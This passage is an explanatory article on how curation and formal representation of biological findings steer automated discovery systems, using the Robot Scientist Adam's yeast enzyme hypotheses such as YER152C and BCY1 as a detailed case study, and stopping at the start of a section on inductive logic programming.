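# How curation and formalization choices steer what automated discovery systems conclude

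## How does an experiment become something a machine can reason about?

Automated discovery systems are computer programs that form scientific hypotheses. Some also control laboratory robots to test those hypotheses. The systems rely on earlier findings that people have curated and formalized. Curation means selecting findings from publications or datasets and entering them in a database in a standard form. Formalization means expressing a finding, hypothesis or experiment in a language with fixed symbols and rules that a program can process. Both involve decisions that another careful person could often have made differently, so when a system reports a discovery, it can be unclear how much of it reflects nature and how much reflects those decisions.

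Suppose a paper reports that baker's yeast lacking gene G grows poorly without lysine, an amino acid that cells need to build proteins and that normal yeast makes for itself. The finding goes through four steps before a program draws a new hypothesis from it in a fifth.

### Choosing the paper

Someone first has to find the paper and read it. For baker's yeast, much of this work falls to the *Saccharomyces* Genome Database at Stanford University, which employs PhD-level biologists as full-time curators. Cherry, Sherlock and Engel (2026) explain in *The Saccharomyces Genome Database* that automated queries search PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and curators then pick out the papers with new data and read them in full. The staff had to refine the queries to catch papers that use "yeast" as well as those that use "cerevisiae", the species name. By 2025 the database held about 100,000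 papers, but the literature has become too large for any team to process in full. The paper on gene G could therefore have stayed unread, and a program working from the database would have no sign that anyone did the experiment.

### Extracting the claim

The curator next decides what the paper established. Balakrishnan, Harris and colleagues (2013), in *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation*, advise curators to work from the experimental results and leave out speculation in the paper's discussion. If the experiments show that a protein transports serine and threonine, and the authors suggest that it transports every amino acid, the curator records only serine and threonine. Sometimes a paper omits a basic fact. One paper on nerve growth in mouse and rat cells used two pieces of donated DNA without naming the species they came from, and only an enquiry to the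 authors established that the sequences were human.

Yeast curators use a special vocabulary for mutants. *Ontology-based cross-species integration and analysis of Saccharomyces cerevisiae phenotypes* describes its four branches: the trait observed, a qualifier, the type of mutation and the type of experiment. Curators also note the strain and the growth conditions. The claim about G might be recorded as "growth, decreased, gene deleted, medium without lysine". This record loses the size of the effect; "decreased" covers both a culture that takes slightly longer to double and one that barely grows.

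The phrase "gene deleted" can also leave out other defects in a strain. Laboratories often take ready-made deletion strains from a shared collection, and *A high-resolution gene expression atlas of epistasis between gene-specific transcription factors* reports that six strains from that source had different defects and had to be remade. If the strain lacking G had a second defect, a paper's claim based on that strain could be false even though the database record matched the paper exactly. A curation error, by contrast, is a mismatch between a database record and the publication it cites, as when a curator types "leucine" for "lysine". Rereading the paper would reveal the typing mistake but not the defective strain.

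The effect of losing a gene can depend on growth conditions. The real yeast gene *SOD1*, for example, codes for an enzyme that removes superoxide, a harmful form of oxygen. Yeast without *SOD1* needs added lysine when it grows in air, but not when it grows without oxygen, as Kwolek-Mirek, Dubicka-Lisowska and colleagues (2023) note in *Changes in a Protein Profile Can Account for the Altered Phenotype*. Suppose gene G behaves the same way, but the paper reporting it doesn't mention air because the flasks were routinely kept in air. The database will then present the need for lysine as if it held under all conditions.

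### Choosing a term and an evidence code

An ontology is a machine-readable list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations allowed between them. The Gene Ontology (GO) defines terms for the molecular functions of gene products, the biological processes they take part in and the places in the cell where they act. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms in the July 2025 release. An annotation is a database record that links an item, such as a gene, to an ontology term. Each annotation has an evidence code that identifies the kind of evidence supporting the link.

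For gene G the curator might pick the term "lysine biosynthetic process" and the code IMP, "inferred from mutant phenotype". A term for a particular enzyme activity would go too far, because Balakrishnan and colleagues allow a function term only where the results show how the gene product does its job, and poor growth in a mutant does not show that. The code also drops detail, since IMP covers a deleted gene, an overactive gene, a chemical inhibitor and a jump in temperature.

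It is harder to decide whether G belongs under lysine synthesis at all, because a mutation can disturb a process indirectly. When yeast loses a gene for RNA splicing (the trimming of RNA copies of genes before use), it makes less protein, because many genes for the protein-making machinery need splicing. Under the guidelines, curators should not annotate splicing genes to protein production. Applying such a rule requires some knowledge of biology beyond the paper. Hill, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Gene Ontology annotations*, describe a gene for basic cell upkeep whose mutation deforms a limb. A curator who knows the gene may attribute the deformity to unhealthy cells and leave limb development out of the record.

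*SOD1* is such a case. Kwolek-Mirek and colleagues attribute the lysine need to superoxide, which disables Lys4p, the enzyme for the second step in making lysine. The *SOD1* enzyme protects Lys4p but does not make lysine itself. A curator who knew something similar about G might hesitate to choose "lysine biosynthetic process", while one who knew nothing else about the gene could reasonably choose it. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite an interview study that found significant variation between GO curators on a test set and could not tie it to their education or experience. The GO Consortium, the group of databases that maintains the ontology, has its curators annotate the same papers and resolve their differences through discussion.

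The list of available terms also changes. In the nearly three years to July 2025, the consortium added 768 terms and removed 4,173, according to Aleksander and colleagues. Some of the removed terms described the outcome of disturbing a cell rather than a process the cell normally carries out. Curators can record only what the current vocabulary has a term for, but they can request a new term when they find a gap.

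### Storing the claim as logic

A program that reasons about metabolism needs data on which enzyme each gene codes for and which reaction that enzyme speeds up. Two resources supply much of this information. An EC number, from the Enzyme Commission's classification, is a code for the reaction an enzyme catalyses; superoxide dismutase, the *SOD1* enzyme, has the number 1.15.1.1. KEGG, the Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes, is a group of 16 manually curated databases that connect genes, enzymes and reactions to hand-drawn maps of metabolic pathways. *Enzyme Databases in the Era of Omics and Artificial Intelligence* explains that each reference map merges pathways from several organisms, and that software then uses a given organism's genome to derive its version of the map.

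Whelan and King (2008), in *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast*, built a model of yeast metabolism in this way. It grew out of their work on the Robot Scientist, the line of automated laboratories that includes Adam. They took an existing numerical model, added genes and reactions from KEGG, and wrote the whole as facts in a restricted form of first-order logic, a formal language for stating relations between objects. In a simplified notation, the facts around gene G could look like this:

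    codes_for(gene_F, enzyme_1)
    catalyses(enzyme_1, lysine_step_1)
    grows_without_lysine(strain_lacking_G, no)

The last line has changed "poorly" to "no". A logic with only two values for growth needs a cut-off, which a person has to set. The oxygen is also lost, unless the modeller gave the relation a place for it. Another team might store the finding in a knowledge graph, a database of items joined by labelled links, with one link from gene G to lysine synthesis. A bare link like this has no place for the conditions either.

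Sometimes the source database cannot represent what the modeller wants. *Comparative Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Gapless Metabolic Networks for Present and Ancestral Species* describes a yeast model whose builders had to list the substances that make up a growing cell. In this list, they replaced glycogen, a storage carbohydrate, with starch because KEGG had no reaction involving glycogen. They also linked genes to reactions through EC numbers, and 1,071 yeast genes shared 370 numbers. A gene whose product is not an enzyme has no EC number, so such a mapping omits it.

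### Inferring a new hypothesis

A system's background knowledge is the set of facts and rules it receives before it forms hypotheses. Suppose that for gene G this includes every reaction on the way to lysine, and a known gene for each reaction except the fourth. Curators at PomBase, a database for fission yeast, found numerous gaps like this when they joined their pathway models into one. Aleksander and colleagues describe these "missing proteins" as known activities with no clearly identified protein to perform them.

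The program now looks for an explanation of why the strain without G needs lysine. If G coded for the enzyme of the fourth step, deleting it would stop lysine production, so the program proposes that G codes for that enzyme. Inferring a hypothesis because it would explain an observation or fill a gap in a model is called abduction. Deduction instead goes from a hypothesis to its consequences, which are certain if the premises are true. An abduced hypothesis is only a candidate, because something else may explain the observation equally well.

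Whether the program can propose that alternative depends on its hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses it can state. In the simplest design, every hypothesis has the form "gene X codes for enzyme Y in this pathway". If G works like *SOD1*, the true explanation is that its product shields a lysine enzyme from superoxide. The program can't state that explanation, but it will still return the best hypothesis it can state.

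How the answer is used afterwards depends on its provenance, the record of where a fact or conclusion came from and what was done to it. *Systematic Analysis of Experimental Phenotype Data Reveals Gene Functions* presents a program that infers gene functions from mutant phenotypes, and says that the program's output deserves less confidence than a curator's annotation and should carry the code for electronic inference. If someone enters the hypothesis about G in a database without such a label, the next program may treat it as an experimental result.

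### What a missing record means

Gene H has no annotation connecting it with lysine, and a program queries the database to find out whether H takes part in making lysine. Under the closed-world assumption, anything not recorded as true counts as false, so the answer is no. The program then removes H from the candidates for the fourth step, which may leave G as the only one. Under the open-world assumption, anything not recorded is unknown, so the database can't settle the question. H stays a candidate, and the laboratory has a reason to test both genes.

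Simulations of metabolism tend to use the closed reading. Without some such convention, a program could hardly ever predict that a strain will fail to grow, because an unrecorded reaction might always make growth possible. Whelan and King's program tallies the substances that each reaction adds to the cell, so a reaction missing from the model adds nothing and does not happen in the simulation. *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (Bjurström, Gower and colleagues, 2026) uses a logical model called LGEM+, which counts a compound as present if a theorem-proving program can derive it from the starting facts and as absent otherwise.

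GO annotations need the open reading, which treats a missing annotation as unknown rather than false, and people have gone wrong by forgetting this. In 2011 Nehrt and colleagues used GO annotations to score how similar genes are in function. They concluded that related but distinct genes within one species resemble each other more than the corresponding genes of humans and mice do, which would upset a standard assumption of biology. One of their cases was *MAP4K2*. The human and mouse versions are 94% identical in sequence but scored only 5% for functional similarity, with 45 annotated terms for the human gene and 13 for the mouse gene. Thomas, Wood and colleagues (2012), in *On the Use of Gene Ontology Annotations to Assess Functional Similarity*, showed that the low score reflected which experiments people had done. Researchers had studied the human protein's part in a signalling chain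 but had apparently never characterised the mouse protein at that level; in mice, they had seen an effect on the transport of vesicles within the cell.

A blank can mean either that no evidence exists or that nobody has entered it. Curators can make it less ambiguous in two ways. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the code ND, "no data", which means that a curator searched the literature and found no reported function. The qualifier NOT records a negative experimental result. For example, one worm gene closely resembles the human gene for a certain enzyme, but it carries a NOT because a test showed that its product lacks the enzyme's activity.

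### Three kinds of choice

People make three kinds of choices along this path. They choose which papers, genes and reactions to include. They choose the terms, logical relations and model used to represent them. And they choose the rule that turns results into conclusions, such as the cut-off for "no growth" or how to treat blanks. One way to find out how much a choice matters is to change it, keep the observations the same, and see whether the conclusion changes.

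Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) found in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* that different versions of GO and its annotations can lead to different readings of the same data. Bjurström and colleagues ran one hypothesis about a yeast gene through two models. For yeast living on glucose, LGEM+ predicted that deleting the gene would change the activity of 37 other genes. A numerical model of reaction rates predicted 564, in part because it made predictions for about three times as many genes.

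Whelan and King tested their model against the same published growth experiments under three definitions of "no growth". The first counted a strain as failing if its gene was essential or if the strain did significantly worse after 5 generations. The second required the poor growth to persist at 15 generations, and the third used another team's method of classifying borderline cases. Under every definition except the most stringent, the model did significantly better than a trivial rule that always predicts growth, so the verdict on the model depended on how "no growth" was defined.

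Some choices make little difference. KEGG does not always specify which way a reaction runs, and *Statistical prediction of microbial metabolic traits from genomes* reports similar results from an analysis run with one-way reactions and again with every reaction reversible.

Rerunning a program on altered records can show that a conclusion is fragile, but it cannot supply an observation that nobody made or kept. For gene G, the informative experiment is to grow the strain without oxygen. The strain will still need lysine if G codes for a lysine enzyme, but not if G works as *SOD1* does. A program whose records and language leave out oxygen cannot propose that test.

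## What did the Robot Scientist Adam conclude, and what did its model rule out?

Adam is a laboratory robot that Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales put into service at the end of 2005 to study the genes of baker's yeast. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), the group reported that Adam had formed hypotheses about what certain genes do and tested them by growing yeast. Its equipment included a freezer of yeast strains, three incubators, two instruments for measuring growth and three robot arms. It could start about a thousand growth experiments a day and run for a few days without help. Two later machines, Eve and Genesis, extended the approach.

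Adam looked for the genes that code for "orphan" enzymes in yeast. Biochemists had evidence that certain reactions take place in yeast, but Adam's database had no gene for the enzymes responsible. One was 2-aminoadipate transaminase (EC 2.6.1.39), which catalyzes a step in making lysine. Researchers had studied it since the 1950s because of its part in antibiotic production, and in the 1960s they found that yeast has at least two versions of it. It was still unclear which genes coded for them.

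### The model of yeast metabolism

Adam's background knowledge included a logical model built by Whelan and King, with about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that cells use and make. The model is a network with metabolites as nodes and enzymes as arcs. Each arc leads from the metabolites a reaction consumes to those it produces. In the model, a strain can grow if the arcs lead from the nutrients in its medium to every essential compound. Deleting a gene removes the arcs that depend on it, and if this leaves no route to an essential compound, the model predicts that the strain won't grow.

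A metabolite in this network is either present or absent. The model leaves out amounts and reaction speeds because biologists did not have most of the numbers a more detailed model would need. It also cannot represent one protein switching another on or off.

Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material*, published with the 2009 paper, describes the model as equal to the best numerical models at predicting which deletions kill the cell. That is true, but on an accuracy measure adjusted for the rarity of essential genes, neither the logical model nor the numerical model significantly beat a rule that always predicts growth. Whelan and King's logical model scored 0.81, and the rule scored 0.82. The logical model did better at predicting growth in a defined medium, the kind of experiment Adam ran.

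### Six steps to a hypothesis

In earlier work on a small part of yeast metabolism, King's group had generated hypotheses by logic alone. This proved too slow for the full model, so Adam used a method based on comparing gene sequences:

1. Find all the reactions in the model that have no gene.
2. Work out which of them the cell needs, in the sense that removing the reaction leaves no path to some essential compound.
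3. Look up the EC number of each.
4. Find genes in other organisms that code for enzymes with that number.
5. Search the yeast genome for genes with similar sequences.
6. Propose that those yeast genes code for the orphan enzyme.

The last step is an abduction. Two genes with similar sequences probably descend from one ancestral gene, and if both kept that gene's function, the yeast gene has the same function as its relative.

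The data on genes came mostly from KEGG, and the group froze its copy in October 2006. According to Aberystwyth University's *Protocol for Hypothesis Generation by BioInformatics*, the group's starting network had 229 reactions with biochemical evidence but no gene. Adam eventually tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The method could not propose genes for a reaction without an EC number, or for an enzyme whose gene nobody had identified in any species. It also could not propose a yeast gene that had evolved its function independently and resembled none of the known genes for it. Testing a hypothesis also required a strain that survives without the gene and a suitable chemical in stock.

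Adam's database held only one gene for the enzyme EC 2.6.1.39, and it came from the rat. A search program called FASTA found three yeast genes resembling it. In order of similarity, they were YER152C, YJL060W (also called *BNA3*) and YGL202W (*ARO8*). All three hypotheses about this enzyme depended on the rat gene, because step four would have found nothing without it.

The search also left out a plausible candidate, the gene *ARO9*. Ohashi, Chaleckis and colleagues (2017), in *Kynurenine aminotransferase activity of Aro8/Aro9 engage tryptophan degradation by producing kynurenic acid*, searched the yeast genome with several human enzymes, including the human 2-aminoadipate transaminase. They found six common matches, among them Adam's three genes and *ARO9*. The review *Evolutionary origin and functional diversification of aminotransferases* lists aminoadipate among the substances that the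 *ARO9* enzyme acts on. *ARO9* was not in any of Adam's 20 hypotheses, so none of Adam's experiments could have counted for or against it.

According to the Aberystwyth protocol, FASTA can miss distant relatives, so the group also used PSI-BLAST, a program that searches in rounds and uses the matches from each round to widen the next. The group allowed up to 20 rounds, which took months of computing for some genes. In the protocol, they advise more suspicion towards matches that appear only in late rounds.

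### How Adam tested a hypothesis

Adam could not directly observe which enzyme a gene codes for, so it tested its hypotheses by measuring yeast growth. It used the model to pick metabolites within two reactions of the orphan enzyme and checked which of them the laboratory had. If the hypothesis was right, adding one of these metabolites should affect the deletion strain's growth differently from that of normal yeast.

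Each test filled a plate of 96 small wells. The plate held normal yeast and the deletion strain, each with and without the added metabolite, with 24 wells for each of the four combinations. Conditions can vary across a plate, so Adam divided it into six Latin squares of 16 wells, in which every combination occurs once in each row and each column. The plate readers measured how cloudy each well became as the yeast multiplied.

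King's group expected small differences in growth, because biologists had already found most of the deletion strains that clearly fail without some nutrient. The model could only predict growth or no growth, so the group used statistics to relate the small differences to its predictions. Aberystwyth University's *Procedure to automatically interpret trial results for novel biology* describes the method. The software reduced each growth curve to 13 numbers, such as the doubling time and the delay before growth began. It then paired every well that contained the metabolite with every well that didn't, and calculated the difference in each of the 13 numbers. With 24 wells of each kind, this gives 576 pairs for a strain.

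A random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, then learned to distinguish the differences found in normal yeast from those found in the deletion strain. The group measured its accuracy on wells left out of training. The 576 pairs came from only 48 wells, so they were not independent and a standard binomial test would have been wrong. The group instead estimated how often the program would reach the same accuracy if the wells were labeled at random.

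Adam confirmed the hypothesis that the metabolite affects the strain's growth if the accuracy was significant, and denied it otherwise. This rule ignores the direction of the effect, so a metabolite that harmed the deletion strain could support the hypothesis as much as one that rescued the strain. The rule also has no "undecided" verdict, so a weak or noisy result becomes a denial. The published procedure gives a significant result as the condition for confirming both a hypothesis and its negation. That must be a slip, since it would make both true at once.

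### YER152C from hypothesis to verdict

When King's group checked three databases in February 2008, all of them gave YER152C practically the same description. Aberystwyth University's *YER152C* (2008) quotes it: a putative protein of unknown function, similar to the aminotransferases Aro8p and Aro9p. Aminotransferase is another word for transaminase, so curators already had a hint of the general type of enzyme. Adam's hypothesis was more specific. In Prolog, the logic programming language of the model, it reads:

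    encodes(yer152c, ec.2.6.1.39)

Soldatova and Rzhetsky (2011), in *Representation of research hypotheses*, follow this hypothesis through Adam's system. The robot could handle strains and chemicals but not genes and enzyme classes, so the software had to turn the hypothesis into three predictions about growth. The first was:

    affects_growth(c00047, delta YER152C)

Here "delta YER152C" is the strain without the gene, and c00047 is KEGG's code for lysine. The other two predictions have the same form, with the codes for saccharopine (c00449) and 2-aminoadipate (c00956). The orphan enzyme makes 2-aminoadipate, which the cell converts to saccharopine and then to lysine. A strain short of the enzyme should therefore benefit from any of the three. Soldatova and Rzhetsky print two of the results:

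    affects_growth(c00047, delta YER152C)
    not_affects_growth(c00449, delta YER152C)

Adam found that lysine made a difference and saccharopine did not. But Soldatova and Rzhetsky's English version of the saccharopine result mislabels the compound, C00449, as lysine. Someone who read only the English would wrongly conclude that lysine had no effect. Aberystwyth University's supporting material gives the correct code for lysine, C00047.

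Adam's software then combined its verdicts on the specific hypotheses into a verdict on the general one. Soldatova and Rzhetsky give the example of a rule that confirms a general hypothesis when two of three specific ones pass. If Adam applied this rule to YER152C, 2-aminoadipate must have passed too. The software confirmed the general hypothesis, with a best accuracy of 74% and a p-value of 0.0332.

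Suppose each of three tests has a 5% chance of passing when the metabolite has no special effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least two pass is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. But all three tests use the same deletion strain, so they may not be independent. If the strain has a second defect, or if losing the gene disturbs the cell in some other way, all three could pass for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The rule also doesn't distinguish between reasons a prediction failed. The hypothesis might be wrong, or yeast might absorb little saccharopine from the medium, in which case the failure isn't evidence against the hypothesis.

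Many of the genes did not have three tests. The number of metabolites per gene ranged from one to eleven, and for two genes the conclusion depended on a single metabolite.

### What LABORS recorded

King's group wrote an ontology called LABORS to describe Adam's work. It has separate classes for hypotheses, observations, results and conclusions, and it nests each piece of research inside a larger one. For YER152C, the path runs from the whole investigation through the study of EC 2.6.1.39, the study of the gene and the trial of lysine to a single well. The first well has 298 growth readings, plus 51 from an earlier stage in which the yeast grew on a rich medium. The full record has ten levels and more than 10,000 units of research, and connects them to 6.6 million measurements. Someone who doubts a conclusion can use the record to check which wells and which decision rule produced it.

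LABORS also stores the negative of each hypothesis as a statement of its own:

    not_encodes(yer152c, ec.2.6.1.39)

Soldatova and Rzhetsky explain that ontologies use the open-world assumption, while the relational database that held Adam's results used the closed-world one, so the software could not safely treat a missing entry as a negative. An explicit statement resolves this for hypotheses that Adam considered, but Adam never proposed the pairing of *ARO9* with EC 2.6.1.39, so that pairing has neither a positive nor a negative statement.

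The group still had to correct the record by hand. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* notes that in May 2010 the relation between research units changed from "has_proposition" to "has_part". The measurements stayed the same, but a program written for the old relation would no longer have been able to navigate the files.

### Twenty hypotheses and twelve new findings

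The 2009 paper reports that Adam confirmed 12 hypotheses that had no previous evidence, with p below 0.05. It also reports that a search of the literature turned up strong evidence for six of the 20. The paper's table of results shows that these are separate groups:

| Result of Adam's test | What the literature showed | Genes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | No clear earlier evidence | *SOL1*, *SOL3*, *SOL4*, *SFA1*, *XYL2*, *THI22*, *GTT2*, *BNA3*, YNR073C, YJL218W, YNR027W, YER152C | 12 |
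| p below 0.05 | Good earlier evidence for the hypothesis | *PNP1*, *ARO8*, *FAU1*, *SLC1*, *FMS1* | 5 |
| p below 0.05 | A known function that may explain the growth data | *BCY1* | 1 |
| p above 0.05 | Good earlier evidence for the hypothesis | *MEU1* | 1 |
| p above 0.05 | No clear earlier evidence | YJL045W | 1 |

Eighteen hypotheses passed the test. Other researchers had already supported five of them, and excluding those five and *BCY1* leaves the twelve. These twelve hypotheses concern only seven enzymes because several genes share a proposed function. For example, *SOL1*, *SOL3* and *SOL4* are all candidates for glucosamine-6-phosphate deaminase.

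The six known cases had looked like orphans because Adam's database was incomplete. In 1998, for example, Urrestarazu and colleagues had shown that the *ARO8* protein has 2-aminoadipate transaminase activity, eight years before King's group froze its data. King's group treated the six as a positive control, a test of the method on cases with known answers. Adam's test passed five of them and missed *MEU1*, whose p-value of 0.1421 was the weakest of the 20. The group called this miss arguably an error of omission.

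It is encouraging that five of the six true hypotheses passed the growth tests, but 18 of the 20 hypotheses passed overall. Judging how strongly a pass supports a hypothesis also requires knowing how often false hypotheses pass, and the study had no set of hypotheses known to be false. Running the same tests on random gene–enzyme pairs would have provided one.

King's group ran a more direct test on the three candidates for EC 2.6.1.39. They purified each protein, mixed it with the enzyme's starting materials and checked whether it made glutamate, one of the products. All three did, and a control protein did not. Aberystwyth University's supporting material still says only that YER152C "also probably encodes" the enzyme.

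Only two of the twelve new findings, *BNA3* and YER152C, had direct support from an enzyme test, since *ARO8* belongs to the known group. Summaries of the project can suggest stronger support. In *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) write that Adam confirmed 12 hypotheses, that manual experiments verified three of these conclusions and that literature searches supported a further six. A reader could easily take this to mean that nine of the twelve had outside support.

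The literature check also required judgement. Many of the 20 genes already had a known function, often with direct experimental evidence. According to Aberystwyth University's annotated version of the table, the group counted a known function against Adam only if it could explain the growth data by itself. It did so only for *BCY1*. For the others, it gave reasons why the known and proposed functions could both be right. The *GTT2* protein is a documented glutathione transferase, but a human gene has both that function and the one Adam proposed. *SOL3* and *SOL4* are annotated as coding for a different enzyme, 6-phosphogluconolactonase, but the group pointed out that the published experiments might not distinguish it from the deaminase Adam proposed.

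These reasons from the people who built Adam support keeping the hypotheses open, but they don't show that the proposed function caused the growth differences. One can ask about *SOL3*, as the group did about *BCY1*, whether losing the known enzyme would be enough to produce the same growth curves.

### Later evidence on the lysine genes

The proposed function of YER152C has since entered the curated databases. As of September 2024, the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information gives the gene's official name as *2-aminoadipate transaminase*. According to the entry, the protein can carry out the reaction but is only predicted to take part in a "biosynthetic process", and lysine is not mentioned. Adam's predicate "encodes" cannot express that distinction, which matters because a purified protein may perform a reaction in a test tube but do little of it in a living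 cell.

In 2008 Wogulis and colleagues found that the protein encoded by *BNA3* can convert kynurenine, a breakdown product of the amino acid tryptophan, into kynurenic acid. King's group took this as support for Adam's hypotheses, because some enzymes that act on kynurenine also act on 2-aminoadipate. Ohashi and colleagues later deleted the candidate genes one by one and measured kynurenic acid in the cells. Deleting *BNA3* or YER152C alone did not lower it. Deleting *ARO9* cut it to 22% of the normal level, and deleting *ARO8* as well cut it to 4%. So other enzymes make most of the kynurenic acid in living yeast. This weakens the kynurenine evidence for Adam's hypotheses but does not refute them, because the experiment did not measure 2-aminoadipate transaminase activity.

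King's group had also made strains lacking two of the three candidate genes at a time, and reported that losing both *ARO8* and *BNA3* is lethal. That would fit the idea that either gene can make up for the loss of the other. But Ohashi and colleagues grew a strain that lacked both of these genes as well as *ARO9* and YER152C. Their medium contained lysine and other amino acids, while the Aberystwyth summary doesn't say which medium the double deletion was tested in. If King's double-deletion strain died for lack of lysine, the two results agree, and both fit Adam's hypotheses. If it died even with lysine supplied, they conflict.

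Reviewers still consider the enzyme an open question. *Evolutionary origin and functional diversification of aminotransferases* credits *ARO8* with a role in making lysine. *Interconnected Set of Enzymes Provide Lysine Biosynthetic Intermediates and Ornithine Derivatives*, a 2023 review, lists two enzymes for this step in baker's yeast but still describes the fungal enzyme as "poorly known".

### The *BCY1* case

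Adam proposed that YIL033C, or *BCY1*, codes for glutaminase, an enzyme that splits ammonia off the amino acid glutamine. The growth data seemed to support this strongly. The model predicted that 11 metabolites would affect a strain without glutaminase differently from normal yeast, and all 11 did. The best accuracy was 92%, the second highest among the 20 hypotheses, and the p-value was below 0.0001.

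But biologists already had good evidence that *BCY1* has a different function. Its protein restrains a protein kinase, an enzyme that changes the activity of other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. Without *BCY1*, the kinase is no longer restrained, and many parts of metabolism can change at once. A strain lacking the gene could therefore respond unusually to many nutrients, including all 11 that Adam tried.

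Adam could not consider this explanation. Its model contained enzymes that turn one metabolite into another, but nothing that controls those enzymes, so it could only hypothesize that *BCY1* codes for glutaminase or that it doesn't. The *Saccharomyces* Genome Database listed the gene's known function, with the evidence code for a direct assay, but Adam's model could not represent a fact about control. More growth experiments of the same kind would not have distinguished the two explanations, because both predict that the 11 metabolites will matter. Testing a metabolite far from glutaminase in the network would have been more useful. If the strain had responded unusually to that as well, a general disturbance would have become the better explanation.

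King's group replied that Adam might still be right, because *BCY1* could be both a part of the kinase and a glutaminase. They noted that strains with a mutated *BCY1* are sensitive to ammonium shortage, and that the sensitivity depends on which part of the gene is mutated. This gives their suggestion some support, since glutaminase releases ammonia. However, yeast uses this kinase to adjust its growth to the nutrient supply, so the gene's known function could also explain the sensitivity. Testing the purified protein for glutaminase activity would be much more informative, but the table lists no such test for *BCY1*.

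The group's publications describe the result differently. The table in the 2009 paper marks *BCY1* with a cross, and the annotated version adds a question mark. The supporting material calls the conclusion a likely error. Sparkes and colleagues call it incorrect, but then allow that the gene might have both functions.

Sparkes and colleagues also argue that mistakes in a database are not very dangerous for a robot scientist, because they will mostly lead to wrong hypotheses that experiments then refute. That argument holds when the wrong hypothesis predicts something the yeast doesn't do. But for *BCY1*, the missing knowledge removed the rival explanation, and the experiments then appeared to confirm the one that was left. Sparkes and colleagues accept that a lack of broader background knowledge is the harder problem, and propose a better model and a wider knowledge base to fix it.

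### When every hypothesis failed

Adam could also work in cycles. As Soldatova and Rzhetsky describe it, the software started with a set of hypotheses, tested them, removed those that failed, and continued until one remained or the resources ran out. When all of them failed, Adam began backtracking, which meant running more experiments to find out which hypothesis it had wrongly removed. The reasoning was that the correct hypothesis was known in advance to be in the set, so noisy measurements must have caused its removal.

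In one of Adam's tasks, King's group had it repeat an earlier experiment on how yeast makes the aromatic amino acids, which include tryptophan, to show that the cycle worked. Aberystwyth University's *Procedure to automatically infer hypotheses relating enzymes and genes aaa* explains that Adam received an incomplete version of the known pathway and had to rediscover the missing links between genes and enzymes. The people running the test knew that the right answer was among the options, so if Adam ruled out every option, an experiment must have given a misleading result.

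With orphan enzymes, nobody can guarantee that the list of hypotheses includes the right one. The sequence search may have missed the right gene, as it did with *ARO9*, or the model may be unable to express the true explanation, as with *BCY1*. Rejecting every hypothesis is then a correct result, and it means that the list was too short. It can also be wrong to aim for a single remaining hypothesis. King's group concluded that three different genes code for EC 2.6.1.39, so confirming one of them was no reason to reject the others.

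Backtracking could help distinguish the two situations. If noise caused the failure, at least one of the rejected hypotheses should do better when Adam repeats the experiments. If the true explanation is missing from the set, they should all keep failing. But the procedure that Soldatova and Rzhetsky describe only selects which hypothesis to bring back, and cannot conclude that none of them is correct.

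Assigning probabilities to hypotheses doesn't remove the problem that the right one may be missing from the set. Soldatova and Rzhetsky describe Adam's approach as Bayesian, which means that each hypothesis starts with a probability and the evidence changes it. The new probability is the old one times the chance of the observed result under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses in the set. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal probabilities, and the observed result had a 1% chance under the first and a 0.1% chance under the second. The first then gets a probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%, even though both predicted the result very badly. To avoid this, the set needs an extra hypothesis that stands for "something else", and a person has to choose its starting probability.

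## How does the choice of formal language limit the theories a system can reach?

A discovery system can rank only the hypotheses that its formal language can express. If the true explanation is not among them, as was probably the case in Adam's test of YIL033C (*BCY1*), evidence for that explanation raises the rank of another hypothesis that predicts the same observations.

### A missing hypothesis in numbers

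Suppose that a yeast strain lacking a certain gene responds unusually to an added metabolite. The system considers two hypotheses. "Enzyme" means that the gene codes for an enzyme that acts on the metabolite. "Neither" means that the gene neither codes for that enzyme nor affects the pathway in any other way. The starting probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The observed effect has a 90% chance under "enzyme" and a 5% chance under "neither". Bayes' rule then gives:

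    P(enzyme) = 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89

A biologist now adds a third hypothesis, "regulator", meaning that the gene controls the pathway's enzymes. It gets a starting probability of 0.3, which comes out of "neither" and leaves that at 0.4. Losing a regulator would also produce the effect 90% of the time:

    P(enzyme) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.56 ≈ 0.48

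Both calculations used the same observation and the same numbers for "enzyme". The first gave "regulator" a probability of zero, although nobody may have consciously decided that regulators were impossible.

Repeating the experiment cannot separate "enzyme" from "regulator", because both predict this effect equally well. If a second, independent run shows the same effect, the probability of "enzyme" rises to 99% in the first calculation but only to 50% in the second, where it can never go higher. As with *BCY1*, only an experiment for which the two hypotheses predict different results could separate them.

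Including a "something else" hypothesis only partly helps, because it makes no predictions from which to calculate its likelihood. If "something else" replaces "regulator" in the example, a guessed likelihood of 0.1 gives "enzyme" a probability of 0.84, while a guess of 0.9 gives it 0.48.

### Language bias

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn logical rules from examples. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) describes the usual task, in which a program receives background knowledge and positive and negative examples of a concept. The program must find rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

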